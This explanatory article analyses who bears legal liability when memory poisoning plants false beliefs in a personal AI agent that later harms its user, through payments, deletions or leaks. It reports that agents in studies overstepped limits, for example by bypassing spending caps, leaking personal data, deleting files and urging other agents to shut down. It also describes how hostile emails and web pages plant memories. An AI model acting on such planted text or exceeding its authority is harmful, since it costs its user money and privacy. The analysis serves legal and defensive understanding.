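# Liability when a compromised personal AI agent harms its user

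## How an attacker plants a false belief in a personal agent, and who is involved

A personal agent is an AI assistant that remembers its user between sessions and can act on the user's accounts, files and messages, for example by paying a bill while the user is asleep. This access makes it worth attacking. Someone who gets a false statement into the agent's memory can make it harm its own user weeks later, and by then the attacker usually can't be reached or has no money. The loss then has to fall on the user, the company that supplied the agent, the company that trained the AI model inside it, the maker of an add-on, or the user's bank. Which of them pays depends on rules of agency, payments, contract, negligence, product liability and consumer protection, most of which predate the technology.

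Personal agents became a mass product in 2026. OpenAI launched one called dots in September and, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, extended it on 2 December to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, including those in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. Each dot runs around the clock on its own cloud computer. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. Meta offers a competitor called Muse. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert quoted in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (October 2026), would love such help with mail and bills but does not yet trust any commercial agent with them. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people run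 on their own machines with a model of their choice. It quickly became popular among developers in late January 2026, and by March it had over 260,000 stars (a rough measure of interest) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article by Li, an insurance actuary.

### How memory poisoning works

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for months needs to store what it has learned. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, starts from this constraint. OpenClaw keeps this memory in plain text files: long-term notes, daily logs and a profile of the user. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent can rewrite all of these files, as well as its own operating instructions.

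Memory poisoning exploits that store. The attacker sends an email or publishes a web page containing a statement that the agent is likely to save. The agent reads the text during a harmless task, such as summarising the inbox, and saves the statement as a fact. The session ends without any loss. Weeks later, the user makes an ordinary request, and the agent retrieves the planted belief along with true entries and acts on it.

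The underlying problem is prompt injection, an attack in which the agent reads text as data but follows it as an instruction. A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and Shapira and colleagues regard it as fundamentally unable to tell them apart. They therefore consider prompt injection a structural feature of these systems and doubt that anyone can simply patch it. An ordinary prompt injection typically stops working when the conversation ends, but memory poisoning "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards", according to a threat analyst interviewed in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026).

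The agent later trusts the entry mostly because it does not check where the entry came from when retrieving it from long-term memory. It therefore treats a line from a stranger's email the same as a line the user typed. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of these attacks, identifies this as the central weakness. The study's attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average across two agents. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether the assistant wrote the false memory, whether it later retrieved it, and whether the memory then influenced what it did. Once an assistant had retrieved a planted memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. That range excludes attempts that failed at the writing or retrieval stage, so the chance that any given hostile email ends in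 harm is lower. *MemoryDojo* found that success rates differed substantially between memory systems, which suggests that a vendor has some control over the risk.

The delay makes these cases awkward for a lawyer. Someone who is talked into a transfer by an impostor on the phone remembers the call, but the user of a poisoned agent remembers only a sensible request that the agent appeared to carry out. The bank received an instruction from the customer's own agent, perhaps sent with the customer's password.

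The delay can also destroy evidence. In the intervening weeks the agent may have summarised the planted entry or merged it with others, the user may have deleted the mail, and the vendor may have replaced the model. Li writes that agents in general leave a thin audit trail and do not behave the same way twice, and here the trail has to reach back to an event that nobody noticed. The delay also lets the user argue that the vendor had weeks to flag the entry, and the vendor can reply that the user had weeks to look through the saved memories and delete the odd ones, as Microsoft (2026) advises all users of AI assistants to do.

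### Documented cases

In the best-known early demonstration, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI in May 2024 that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. The planted memories were harmless. ChatGPT recorded that the user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix, according to a press account quoted in *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024). OpenAI closed the ticket, classing the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In June, Rehberger demonstrated that a planted memory could make ChatGPT's Mac application send everything the user typed, in every later conversation, to an attacker's server. OpenAI fixed that in September 2024. Rehberger's own account, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, stresses that the fix closed the route by which the data left, but a web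 page could still write to the memory. In 2025, the security firm Tenable's advisory *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reported a new way of planting memories that OpenAI had not yet patched.

The closed ticket may matter more for liability than the bug does, because it shows that OpenAI knew by May 2024 that strangers could write to its product's memory. Others in the industry could have read about the problem since September 2024.

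In February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying to plant beliefs in AI assistants as a form of marketing. Its security researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to make assistants remember the company as a trusted or preferred source. The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, and free tools for building such buttons were already available. Some of the prompts promoted health and financial sites. Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied by assistant and over time. The report describes no actual financial losses; its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. Every case traced back to a real business, not the anonymous thief usually pictured as the attacker. A business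 has an address and assets, so a user harmed by such a prompt would have someone to sue.

*Agents of Chaos*, also from February 2026, shows what happens when the poisoned system can act. Shapira and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents mailboxes, lasting memory and wide control over isolated machines, then invited twenty AI researchers to attack them for two weeks. One researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added new rules. When reminded to consult it, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed members from the server when asked to enforce a list of bans the researcher had slipped in, and it shared the link with another agent without being prompted. The harmful rules were added to the document after the agent saved the link, so a court that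 examined only the memory file would have found nothing wrong with it.

Other cases in the study involved no planted memory but show harms that a planted memory could cause. One agent refused a direct request for a social security number, but when a stranger asked for the emails themselves, it returned them with the number and bank details intact. It also disclosed medical information in that test. Another agent deleted its own memory files for a researcher posing as its owner. In another case, a researcher claimed that a bank account number in a stored email was wrong and repeatedly tried to get the agent to change it, but the agent refused. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur. They also gave their agents far more freedom than a cautious vendor would, so the study is weak evidence of how a commercial product would have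 fared.

In July, four research teams broke AI agents within ten days, one of them through poisoned memory, according to Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026). In November, PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) described tests by Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed user-set policies and lifted spending caps.

News coverage up to early December 2026 appears to contain no documented case of a consumer who lost money through memory poisoning. Quasa's *AI Agents Can Retain Poisoned Web Claims for Months* (2026), from a minor trade outlet, said in August that there was no evidence of widespread commercial exploitation. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such losses are rare, because a victim may never learn of the attack and would probably report a mistaken payment or a faulty product.

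The public record does include cases where an agent caused a loss without an attacker, as well as attacks with no reported loss. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on tort law, retells a *New York Times* story about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), and Heyneman ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, also without an attacker. Li reports that a review of OpenClaw's add-on marketplace had found 341 malicious items by February 2026 and that these had compromised more than 9,000 installations, but gives no figure for the owners' losses.

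### A rent payment and three variants

In an invented case, a tenant uses a personal agent that reads incoming email and can pay from the tenant's bank account. An attacker emails the tenant, falsely stating that the landlord's bank details have changed. The agent saves the new details, and the tenant never opens the email. Three weeks later, the tenant tells the agent to pay the rent. The agent sends $3,000 to the attacker, who empties the receiving account the same day. The tenant has lost $3,000 and still owes the landlord $3,000. The tenant told the agent to pay the rent but never agreed to pay a stranger, and a bank's duty to refund the money depends heavily on which of those facts counts.

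Each element of the story has some support in published work. Antipov (2026), in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам*, a report in the Russian trade press, describes an attack called MEMGHOST that plants a false memory in an OpenClaw-type agent with a single email. Even a model trained to ignore outside instructions saved the false data in 49% of cases. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* summarises a threat model from the security firm Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent trusts in unrelated tasks weeks later. Its examples include fabricated suppliers and support contacts. The agent in *Agents of Chaos* that refused to alter a bank account number is evidence on the other side, but perhaps weak evidence, because the researcher was asking it to tamper with stored mail, while updating a landlord's details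 is the sort of chore people buy an agent for.

The same mechanism can do quite different kinds of harm, and the kind of harm affects which legal claims are open.

| Case | Planted belief | Later request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | The landlord's bank details have changed | Pay the rent | $3,000 goes to the attacker |
| Photos | The family photo folder is a spare copy | Free up some storage | The agent deletes the only copies |
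| Medical records | The attacker's address belongs to the user's new clinic | Send my records to the clinic | A stranger has the records |
| Medicine | The doctor has changed the dosing times | Remind me when to take my medicine | The user follows a false schedule and suffers an injury |

The photos have no market price. After the leak, the user still has the medical records but no longer controls who reads them. In the medicine case, the agent only gives advice, and the user takes the pill. Yao treats this as a separate kind of interaction, in which the human carries out the AI's instructions, and compares it to relying on a professional's bad advice.

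### The parties

The attacker is liable for all of the harm but is the least useful defendant to sue, for the reasons already given. The user is the victim, but also chose the agent, granted it access and may have ignored a warning.

The vendor supplies the agent under its own name, decides how its memory works and writes the terms of service. The model developer trained the underlying model. One company can be both, as OpenAI is for dots, which runs on its GPT-6 Astra model. With OpenClaw the roles are separate, because the user picks the model. Shapira and colleagues ran their agents on two models from different developers, Claude and Kimi. OpenClaw may not have a vendor in the ordinary sense, since its creator handed the project to an open-source foundation.

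The add-on maker supplies a plugin or connector, such as the one the agent uses to read mail. Some add-on makers are established software companies, and some are attackers, such as those behind the malicious items in OpenClaw's marketplace. The bank is involved only in the rent case. It may not know that an agent is involved, and it may object when it finds out. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, major US banks reported in October 2026 that agents they had never vetted were operating inside customers' accounts. Many of these customers had handed over a username and password, against the bank's terms.

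The agent is not among these parties because nobody can sue it. AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, as Li notes, and lawyers attribute their acts to the people or companies behind them. Deciding which of them is responsible is difficult. After one of their agents wiped its owner's mail setup at an outsider's request, Shapira and colleagues asked, but did not answer, whether the fault lay with the outsider, the agent, the owner, the developers of the framework or the provider of the model.

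### Basic legal concepts

The tenant's possible claims fall into two broad groups, contract and tort. The tenant has contracts with the vendor and the bank, and can claim that either of them broke an agreed term or one that the law adds to the contract. Tort is the law of civil wrongs, and it allows claims between people who have no contract, such as an injured pedestrian and a driver. If a separate company trained the model, the tenant probably has no contract with it and would need tort or a statute to sue it. The same is often true of the maker of an add-on.

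Negligence is the tort of failing to take reasonable care. The tenant would have to show that the vendor owed a duty of care, breached it (say, by letting any incoming mail write to the memory unchecked), and so caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. The quality of the available security defences is therefore central to a negligence claim. Under strict liability, the tenant would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, and the vendor could lose even if it had taken reasonable care. The available defences can matter here too, because some tests of defect compare the product with a safer design.

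Both routes require factual and legal causation. Factual causation means that the loss would not have happened without the planted belief. Proving it requires proving each stage that Pulipaka and colleagues measured: the agent saved the false details, retrieved them three weeks later, and paid the wrong account because of them. If the tenant had also typed in the wrong details by hand, proof of the last stage would fail.

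The legal half of causation requires a link between failure and loss that is close enough for liability to be fair, and courts usually put this in terms of what was foreseeable. Here, a stranger's crime and a series of software steps that nobody directed come between the vendor's failure and the tenant's loss. A third party's crime can break the chain of causation, but it generally does not where the crime is the very risk that the defendant should have guarded against, and theft is the obvious risk of a memory that strangers can write to. The software's independence raises a newer question. Yao argues that foreseeability is harder to apply when neither developer nor user can predict the particular path an agent will take. Other scholars answer that it is enough to foresee the general type of failure. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care but thinks it leaves unsolved the harder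 problem of dividing the blame among several parties. The other scholars' answer looks strong for memory poisoning, given how long the attack has been public. In any case, a California statute known as AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomy as a complete defence.

The last concept, pure economic loss, weakens the tenant's case the most. It means lost money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property, such as the missing $3,000. Courts in the United States and England are generally reluctant to award it in negligence, partly because they fear unlimited claims, though they make exceptions. This rule does not affect the user whom the false medicine schedule injured. The deleted photos are a less certain case because legal systems disagree on whether wiping a file damages property, and the leaked medical records fall mainly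 under privacy and data protection law. Negligence therefore offers the least for the theft of money, which is probably the most likely of the four attacks. The tenant has better claims against the bank under payment law and against the vendor under its contract.

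## When the agent's acts count as the user's own

Whether the tenant can recover the $3,000 depends partly on whether the payment counts as the tenant's own act. Since nobody can sue the agent, a court has to attribute its acts to a person or company, most obviously whoever was using it. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its website chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own answer.

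Courts could treat an AI agent as a tool, so that its acts count as its user's own. Or they could borrow the law on human agents, under which a principal (the person an agent acts for) generally has to honour only the deals that the agent had authority to make. Strictly speaking, that law doesn't cover software, because a legal agent must be a person and under current American doctrine a program is an instrument of its user, as Powell explains. The choice hardly matters when the agent works properly, but it may decide the case when the agent has been hijacked, because a user whose agent counts as a tool can't argue that it exceeded its authority.

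### Purchases the user never wanted

American statutes on electronic contracts mostly follow the tool approach. The main one is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of it or reviewed the terms. Under section 9, an electronic order belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and under the official comments, a person's acts include those of their "electronic agent". The drafters reasoned that a tool has no will of its own, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. They also foresaw that programs might learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if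 that happened.

This can work against a user. Suppose a marketer who earns commission on a shop's sales tricks the agent into believing that the tenant's doctor has recommended a $900 air purifier. When the tenant later asks the agent to order whatever the flat still needs, the agent buys the purifier from the shop, which doesn't know about the trick.

The tenant will want to plead a mistake, but the tenant's own program made the error, and the Act's rule for individuals covers mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's program. Under section 10, an individual who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website can escape the mistake if the site gave no chance to correct it and the individual reports it promptly, returns the goods and has had no benefit from them. Unless the two sides had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error, the official comments leave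 a "system error" like the tenant's to the general law of mistake. That law mostly helps someone whose counterpart had reason to know of the mistake. A shop that receives an ordinary order for one purifier has no such reason, though an order for 1,000 might be different.

The tenant might instead argue that the order was never the tenant's act. The comments allow proof of fraud or forgery, and they mention that the other side can use security procedures to answer a claim that a hacker intervened. This seems to assume an impostor who sends an order from outside. After memory poisoning, the order comes from the tenant's own agent, with the tenant's password, so a security check would confirm its origin and miss the fraud. The federal E-SIGN Act adds little, because it protects contracts made by electronic agents only where their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and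 that attribution depends on other law.

Proskauer concludes that the user may well have to honour such a purchase and then seek reimbursement from the tool's developer. Its examples all involve mistakes, such as buying a £250 pair of shoes on a $100 budget, rather than attacks. But nothing in its reasoning suggests that an honest shop should be worse off because someone tricked the buyer's software.

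The United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL) takes, if anything, a firmer position in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An unexpected outcome does not by itself defeat attribution. According to the official guide, the law covers AI systems with unpredictable outputs, and UNCITRAL left out the word "autonomous" to avoid implying that a system has a will of its own. The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, and it leaves consumer protection law in place.

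### Whether a planted belief falls within the user's authority

The law on human agents offers the tenant more arguments. Its usual starting point in the United States is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of case law. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act as it does. It has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes it has authority because of something the principal did.

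Actual authority covers more than the principal's explicit instructions. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then gets on the phone. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx when the postal service would have charged $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because a reasonable person with the same knowledge might have made the same choice.

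In a memory-poisoning case, actual authority depends on what the attacker planted. If it was a disguised order, such as "with every bill, also send $50 to this account", the agent had no actual authority to send the extra $50, because that authority has to come from the principal's own communications, not a stranger's email. A false fact, such as new bank details for the landlord, is a harder case because the tenant did tell the agent to pay the rent. A human assistant who received a convincing letter about the new details might reasonably have believed that the tenant wanted the money sent there. But a careful assistant would probably have phoned the landlord first, since criminals often use this trick. If so, the agent had no actual authority for the payment, even though it was carrying out the tenant's instruction.

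This helps the tenant less than it might seem. The thief can't rely on anyone's authority, and the bank's duty to refund depends on separate rules about authorised payments. Authority matters most against an honest outsider such as the shop, which can instead rely on apparent authority. A tenant who linked the agent to a shop account and saved a card there has arguably told the shop that the agent may buy things. Frankfurt Kurnit considers the law on consumers' agents unsettled, and expects it to depend on what the consumer delegated, how they set up the agent, and what confirmations the process included.

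Apparent authority can also continue after actual authority ends, for as long as the outsider can reasonably believe in it. A user who discovers a planted belief should therefore delete it and also warn the shops involved. A user who learns the truth and keeps the purifier anyway risks ratifying the purchase, meaning approving it afterward. The shop loses this protection if it planted the belief itself, as the companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons tried to do.

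Desai and Riedl explain that the law protects outsiders because nobody could safely deal with an agent if principals could keep its good bargains and disown the bad ones. That is a good reason to protect the honest shop, but it does not excuse the vendor from liability, because the vendor did not rely on the agent's authority and was far better placed than the shop to prevent the attack.

The tenant could also use agency law against the vendor, which, unlike its software, is a legal person. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that a software vendor had acted as the agent of employers who used its screening tools. If a vendor were the tenant's agent in this sense, it would owe the tenant a duty to stay within its authority and to take the care normal for such agents. But agency requires both sides to agree that the vendor acts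 on the tenant's behalf and under the tenant's control, and few vendors are likely to concede that.

Desai and Riedl prefer to use agency law to list harms for engineers to prevent, rather than apply it directly to software. Engineers could, for instance, restrict what an agent can do through the interfaces that connect it to other services.

### Yao's framework and the hijacked agent

Yao thinks existing doctrine can do more, provided that courts look at how the user and the agent divided the work. The paper distinguishes three types of interaction:

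- In pure tool use, the human controls each step, and ordinary product liability applies.
- In collaborative planning, either the human sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the human carries it out. Yao compares the first arrangement to hiring an independent contractor, whose client generally doesn't answer for the contractor's methods, and the second to professional malpractice.
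- In autonomous drift, the agent substitutes a goal that nobody approved. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic", a departure from work so complete that the employer is no longer liable for it, and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

Courts would classify the harmful step by using the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, tool use and approvals, to answer four questions. Did the human set an overall goal? Do the logged steps connect that goal to the harm? Did the agent have permission for the step? Did it do something high-risk, such as making an irreversible payment, without asking first?

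Yao applies this method to the Davos case, in which Sebastian Heyneman's agent negotiated overnight with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. When Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. Yao classes the agent's agreement as collaborative planning, because the sponsorship was still a means to the goal Heyneman had set. A general request for meetings should not authorise a five-figure commitment, so liability may fall on whichever company let the agent agree to terms without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts. Yao has not yet tested these proposals against court decisions.

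The framework fits a hijacked agent less well. In the rent case, the log shows a goal, ordinary steps towards it and permission to pay. Only the last question reveals a problem, which is that the agent sent the money without checking. The agent had made an earlier mistake three weeks before, when it saved the new bank details from an email. It is unclear whether that was drift, because nobody asked for the change, but keeping a landlord's details up to date is a normal chore. Yao allows a court to classify different steps of one incident differently, so the framework can handle the three-week gap if the log goes back far enough.

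The frolic analogy is weaker. Under the American Law Institute's rule, employees leave the scope of their employment when they act independently with no intent to serve the employer. A clerk who pays a forged invoice is still trying to serve the employer. By that logic, the user remains responsible when the agent acts on a false fact, but might not be when it follows a disguised order. Both the frolic rule and the contractor rule also determine only whether a principal must compensate an outsider. Here the tenant lost the $3,000, and needs a claim against the vendor to recover it.

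Yao's safeguards need adapting too. One is a periodic check that the agent is still pursuing the user's goals, but the rent payment would pass that check because the goal never changed. A confirmation request would help only if it showed the new account and where the details came from, because a tenant who sees only "Pay rent, $3,000?" will say yes.

### The user's own fault

If the user does have a tort claim, the vendor will probably reply that the user was careless too. Under comparative fault, a court reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share of the blame. English courts do much the same under a 1945 statute. American states differ on what happens when the share is large, and a few, Maryland among them, keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault at all bars the claim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*,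 describe the main versions. Applied to a $3,000 loss, they would give the tenant these amounts:

| Rule | Tenant 10% at fault | 49% | 50% | 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault, no cut-off | $2,700 | $1,530 | $1,500 | $1,470 |
| Cut-off at 51% | $2,700 | $1,530 | $1,500 | $0 |
| Cut-off at 50% | $2,700 | $1,530 | $0 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Assumption of risk is a separate defence that applies when the victim knew of a particular danger and voluntarily accepted it. It can defeat a claim outright, but many states now treat some forms of it as part of comparative fault.

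The user's carelessness counts only if it helped cause the loss. Installing an unvetted add-on is irrelevant if the attack came by email. If the add-on did carry the attack, a user who found it on an obscure forum has a weaker case than one who found it in the vendor's own store.

A user who switches off confirmations probably gives the vendor its best argument. Yao accepts that choosing autonomous mode may increase the user's share of fault or support a defence of assumption of risk, if the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. That choice would not excuse the vendor for every serious act that followed, and the vendor would also have to show that a confirmation would have revealed the problem. Leaving confirmations on may not protect users much, since Yao and Proskauer both expect people to get used to approving requests without reading them closely.

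Warnings vary in the same way. A user learns almost nothing about a particular payment from a notice in the settings that AI can make mistakes. But if a message warns that the landlord's account number was changed last month because of an unverified email, the user knows what to do, and ignoring the warning would be hard to defend.

The main disagreement is about broad permissions. The user can argue that a planted belief is almost undetectable. The tenant got no sign that the agent had saved anything, and even a user who reads the saved memories may see only a plausible account number. The vendor can reply that the user didn't need to detect anything, because the user chose to give one program access to both a bank account and an inbox that strangers can write to, and could have kept them apart or set a low payment limit.

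The reply has some merit, but vendors sell personal agents for their combined access to mail and money. A user who accepts that combination is using the product as intended, which is hard to call careless. The reply is stronger against someone who rejected a payment limit that the vendor offered and clearly explained. It is also stronger against a person who runs OpenClaw at home and decides what it can access than against a subscriber who accepted the vendor's default settings.

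### How mock jurors divided the blame

In many American cases a jury would set the percentages. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people might do this in a November 2026 experiment, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 199 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, an online research panel, and taught them a simplified legal test of fault. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents, for 398 sets of answers in total. In the four accidents, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a man with a kidney condition followed a friend's fasting advice on top of an AI diet plan, a chatbot leaked an unpublished novel, and an AI system deleted a shop's business data. Each accident cost the victim $100,000.

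The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that made and deployed it, and the AI system. They then learned that the AI system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and they divided the fault again without it. In the third round, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a live calculator showed the result. Nguyen and colleagues randomly assigned a third of the participants to rules without cut-offs. The others learned one rule with a cut-off, which concerned either the victim's share or a defendant's liability for the whole loss.

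Among the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both accidents, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system at least once. They did so more often when its maker had helped cause the harm, in 40% of answers about the leaked novel compared with 10% of those about the diet plan.

Participants then had to reassign the AI's share of the blame. Three of them had each assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's 15% to the company. Another scaled up the other three shares in proportion, which raised the victim's to 12%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

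When the AI was taken off the list, at least some of its share of the blame moved to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 sets of answers (73%) that had given it any. Much of this was simple rescaling, and the victim or user took on more blame than a proportional split would give them in 26 of 95 sets (27%). Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that repeated the task with the AI still on the list, so some of the movement may just be people changing their minds.

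The problem could be worse for personal agents than these figures suggest. In the experiment, the victim and the user were different people, but the tenant is both, so blame shifted to either role would reduce the tenant's compensation. But none of the accidents involved a hijacked AI, and jurors might be more sympathetic to someone whom a criminal had deceived through their own software.

Participants seem to have blamed the victims heavily for ignoring warnings. In the second round, they assigned an average of 64% of the fault to the man with the kidney condition, who had disregarded advice to see a doctor, and 41% to the shop owner, who had ignored two emails recommending backups. Nguyen and colleagues intended the victim in both stories to be about half at fault, so the averages don't predict a typical case. But a victim found 64% at fault would recover nothing in a state with a 50% cut-off.

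Jurors who dislike such a result could lower the victim's share to avoid it, and a few participants may have done so. One cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% but gave the same reasons as before. Another, under contributory negligence, lowered it from 20% to zero after reconsidering what the victim could have foreseen. None of the participants who explained such a change mentioned the money.

Most people didn't change their answers. Across all four rules with cut-offs, 10 of 258 sets of answers crossed the cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not learned of one. The estimated shift in the victim's favour was 2.2 percentage points for contributory negligence and 4.7 for the 50% cut-off, and neither was statistically significant. Pooling all four rules gave a small but significant shift of 3.9 points. This was a weak test, because in the contributory negligence group only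 14 of 58 sets of answers had started with the victim's fault between 1% and 20%, where people would be most tempted to round down to zero. Real jurors also deliberate together, and judges don't always tell them how their percentages will affect the outcome. Still, a tenant in Maryland whom a jury considers 10% at fault shouldn't count on the jury to lower that figure to zero out of sympathy.

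## Who carries the loss when the agent sends money to a thief

In the United States, the tenant's best hope of recovering the $3,000 is the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It requires a bank to refund most of the money that leaves a consumer's account without the consumer's authority, even if the bank did nothing wrong. The detailed rules are in Regulation E, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers and explains in an official commentary. The Act makes an exception for transfers by someone to whom the customer gave a card or password. The scope of that exception came into dispute in October 2026, when large American banks began saying that customers are responsible for whatever an outside AI agent does with their accounts.

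### The payment under Regulation E

Who carries the loss depends first on the payment method. The Act covers debit cards, payment apps such as Zelle, and transfers over the ACH network, which carries most American payroll and direct debits. It doesn't cover bank wires. State law governs those and usually leaves the loss with the customer if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure in good faith. A user can therefore lose the Act's protection because the agent chose a wire. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade body for American retail banks, similarly warns that agents looking for low fees could route payments through stablecoins or other new channels with fewer safeguards.

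If the agent used ACH, the payment counts as an unauthorised transfer when someone other than the tenant initiated it without actual authority and the tenant got no benefit from it. The last condition is easy to meet here because the tenant still owes the rent, but it is harder to meet with purchases. In *New Reg E Liability*, written from the point of view of a lawyer for banks, Lande (2026) imagines an agent that orders 260 chicken nuggets. Lande expects the customer to have trouble showing that the order brought no benefit. A user who keeps an unwanted air purifier would have the same trouble. Banks must also correct an "incorrect" transfer, but a bank that sent the money exactly where the instruction directed it probably hasn't made an incorrect transfer.

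If the transfer was unauthorised, the tenant bears only a limited part of the loss, and the limit depends on how quickly the tenant reports the transfer.

| What happens | The most the tenant can lose |
|---|---|
| The tenant reports the $3,000 payment within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| The tenant learns of the theft but waits a month, and a second $3,000 goes out in the meantime | $500 |
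| The tenant overlooks the payment on a bank statement, and another $3,000 goes out more than 60 days after the bank sent that statement | That $3,000, plus up to $500 of the earlier losses |

The two-day period starts when the customer learns of the loss or theft of a card or password, so the weeks in which the planted belief went unnoticed don't count against the tenant. Reporting a single payment late also costs little, because the higher amounts cover only money that left after the deadline, and only if the bank can show that a prompt report would have saved it. The tenant might even argue for no liability, since nobody lost or stole the password. The 60-day deadline is a greater risk because a rent payment for the usual amount looks normal on a statement, though most landlords would complain about missing rent well before the 60 days ran out.

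A customer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits. Under the official commentary, a customer who writes a PIN on the card keeps the same protection as one who memorises it. A bank therefore can't argue that the customer was careless to give the agent broad permissions, as a vendor would in a negligence case. The bank must also prove that the transfer was authorised. It normally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it credits the account in the meantime. A customer who sues and wins can recover legal fees and an extra $100 to $1,000, which makes a $3,000 claim more attractive to a lawyer.

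### Whether the tenant "furnished" access

None of this applies if the transfer falls under the exception. A transfer is not unauthorised if the customer furnished the card, code or other means of access to the person who initiated it. The commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed. The customer is fully liable for those transfers until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make them. If a customer hands over a payment card for a sandwich and gets a Tesla, as a speaker quoted in Backbase's *AI in banking* describes, the bank doesn't owe a refund for the Tesla.

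The bank will argue that the tenant's agent is in the same position, and that the tenant must bear any loss from what it did with the password because the tenant gave it the password. The Consumer Bankers Association was more cautious in January 2026, writing that consumers "may be liable" for such mistakes and that it was uncertain how the old rules applied.

The tenant will answer that the thief initiated the payment by deceit. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if it comes from someone who obtained the card or password through fraud or robbery. The CFPB added in its 2021 FAQs that customers who are tricked into revealing a password have not furnished it to the person who tricked them. The FAQs don't bind a court, but they show that handing over a password does not always defeat a customer's claim.

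The weak point is that this thief influenced software that already had the password and never obtained it directly. The tenant can reply that malware often works the same way, by sending money during a banking session the customer opened, and few people would say that a malware victim had authorised the payment.

A comparison with human victims helps the bank, though. If the false email had deceived the tenant into paying the thief by hand, the tenant would probably get no refund under the Act, because American courts have generally refused refunds to customers whom a scammer talked into sending the money themselves. If the email had deceived a human assistant who held the tenant's password, the exception would probably apply. It is hard to explain why the tenant should do better because the email deceived a program instead of a person.

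That argument is much weaker when the attacker plants a disguised order, such as the extra $50 with every bill. The attacker, not the user, decided to make that payment, and the agent works much like malware. Regulation E may therefore protect the victim of a crude attack better than the victim of a subtle one. In the case of the false landlord details, the bank seems to have the slightly better argument, but a court could reasonably rule for the user.

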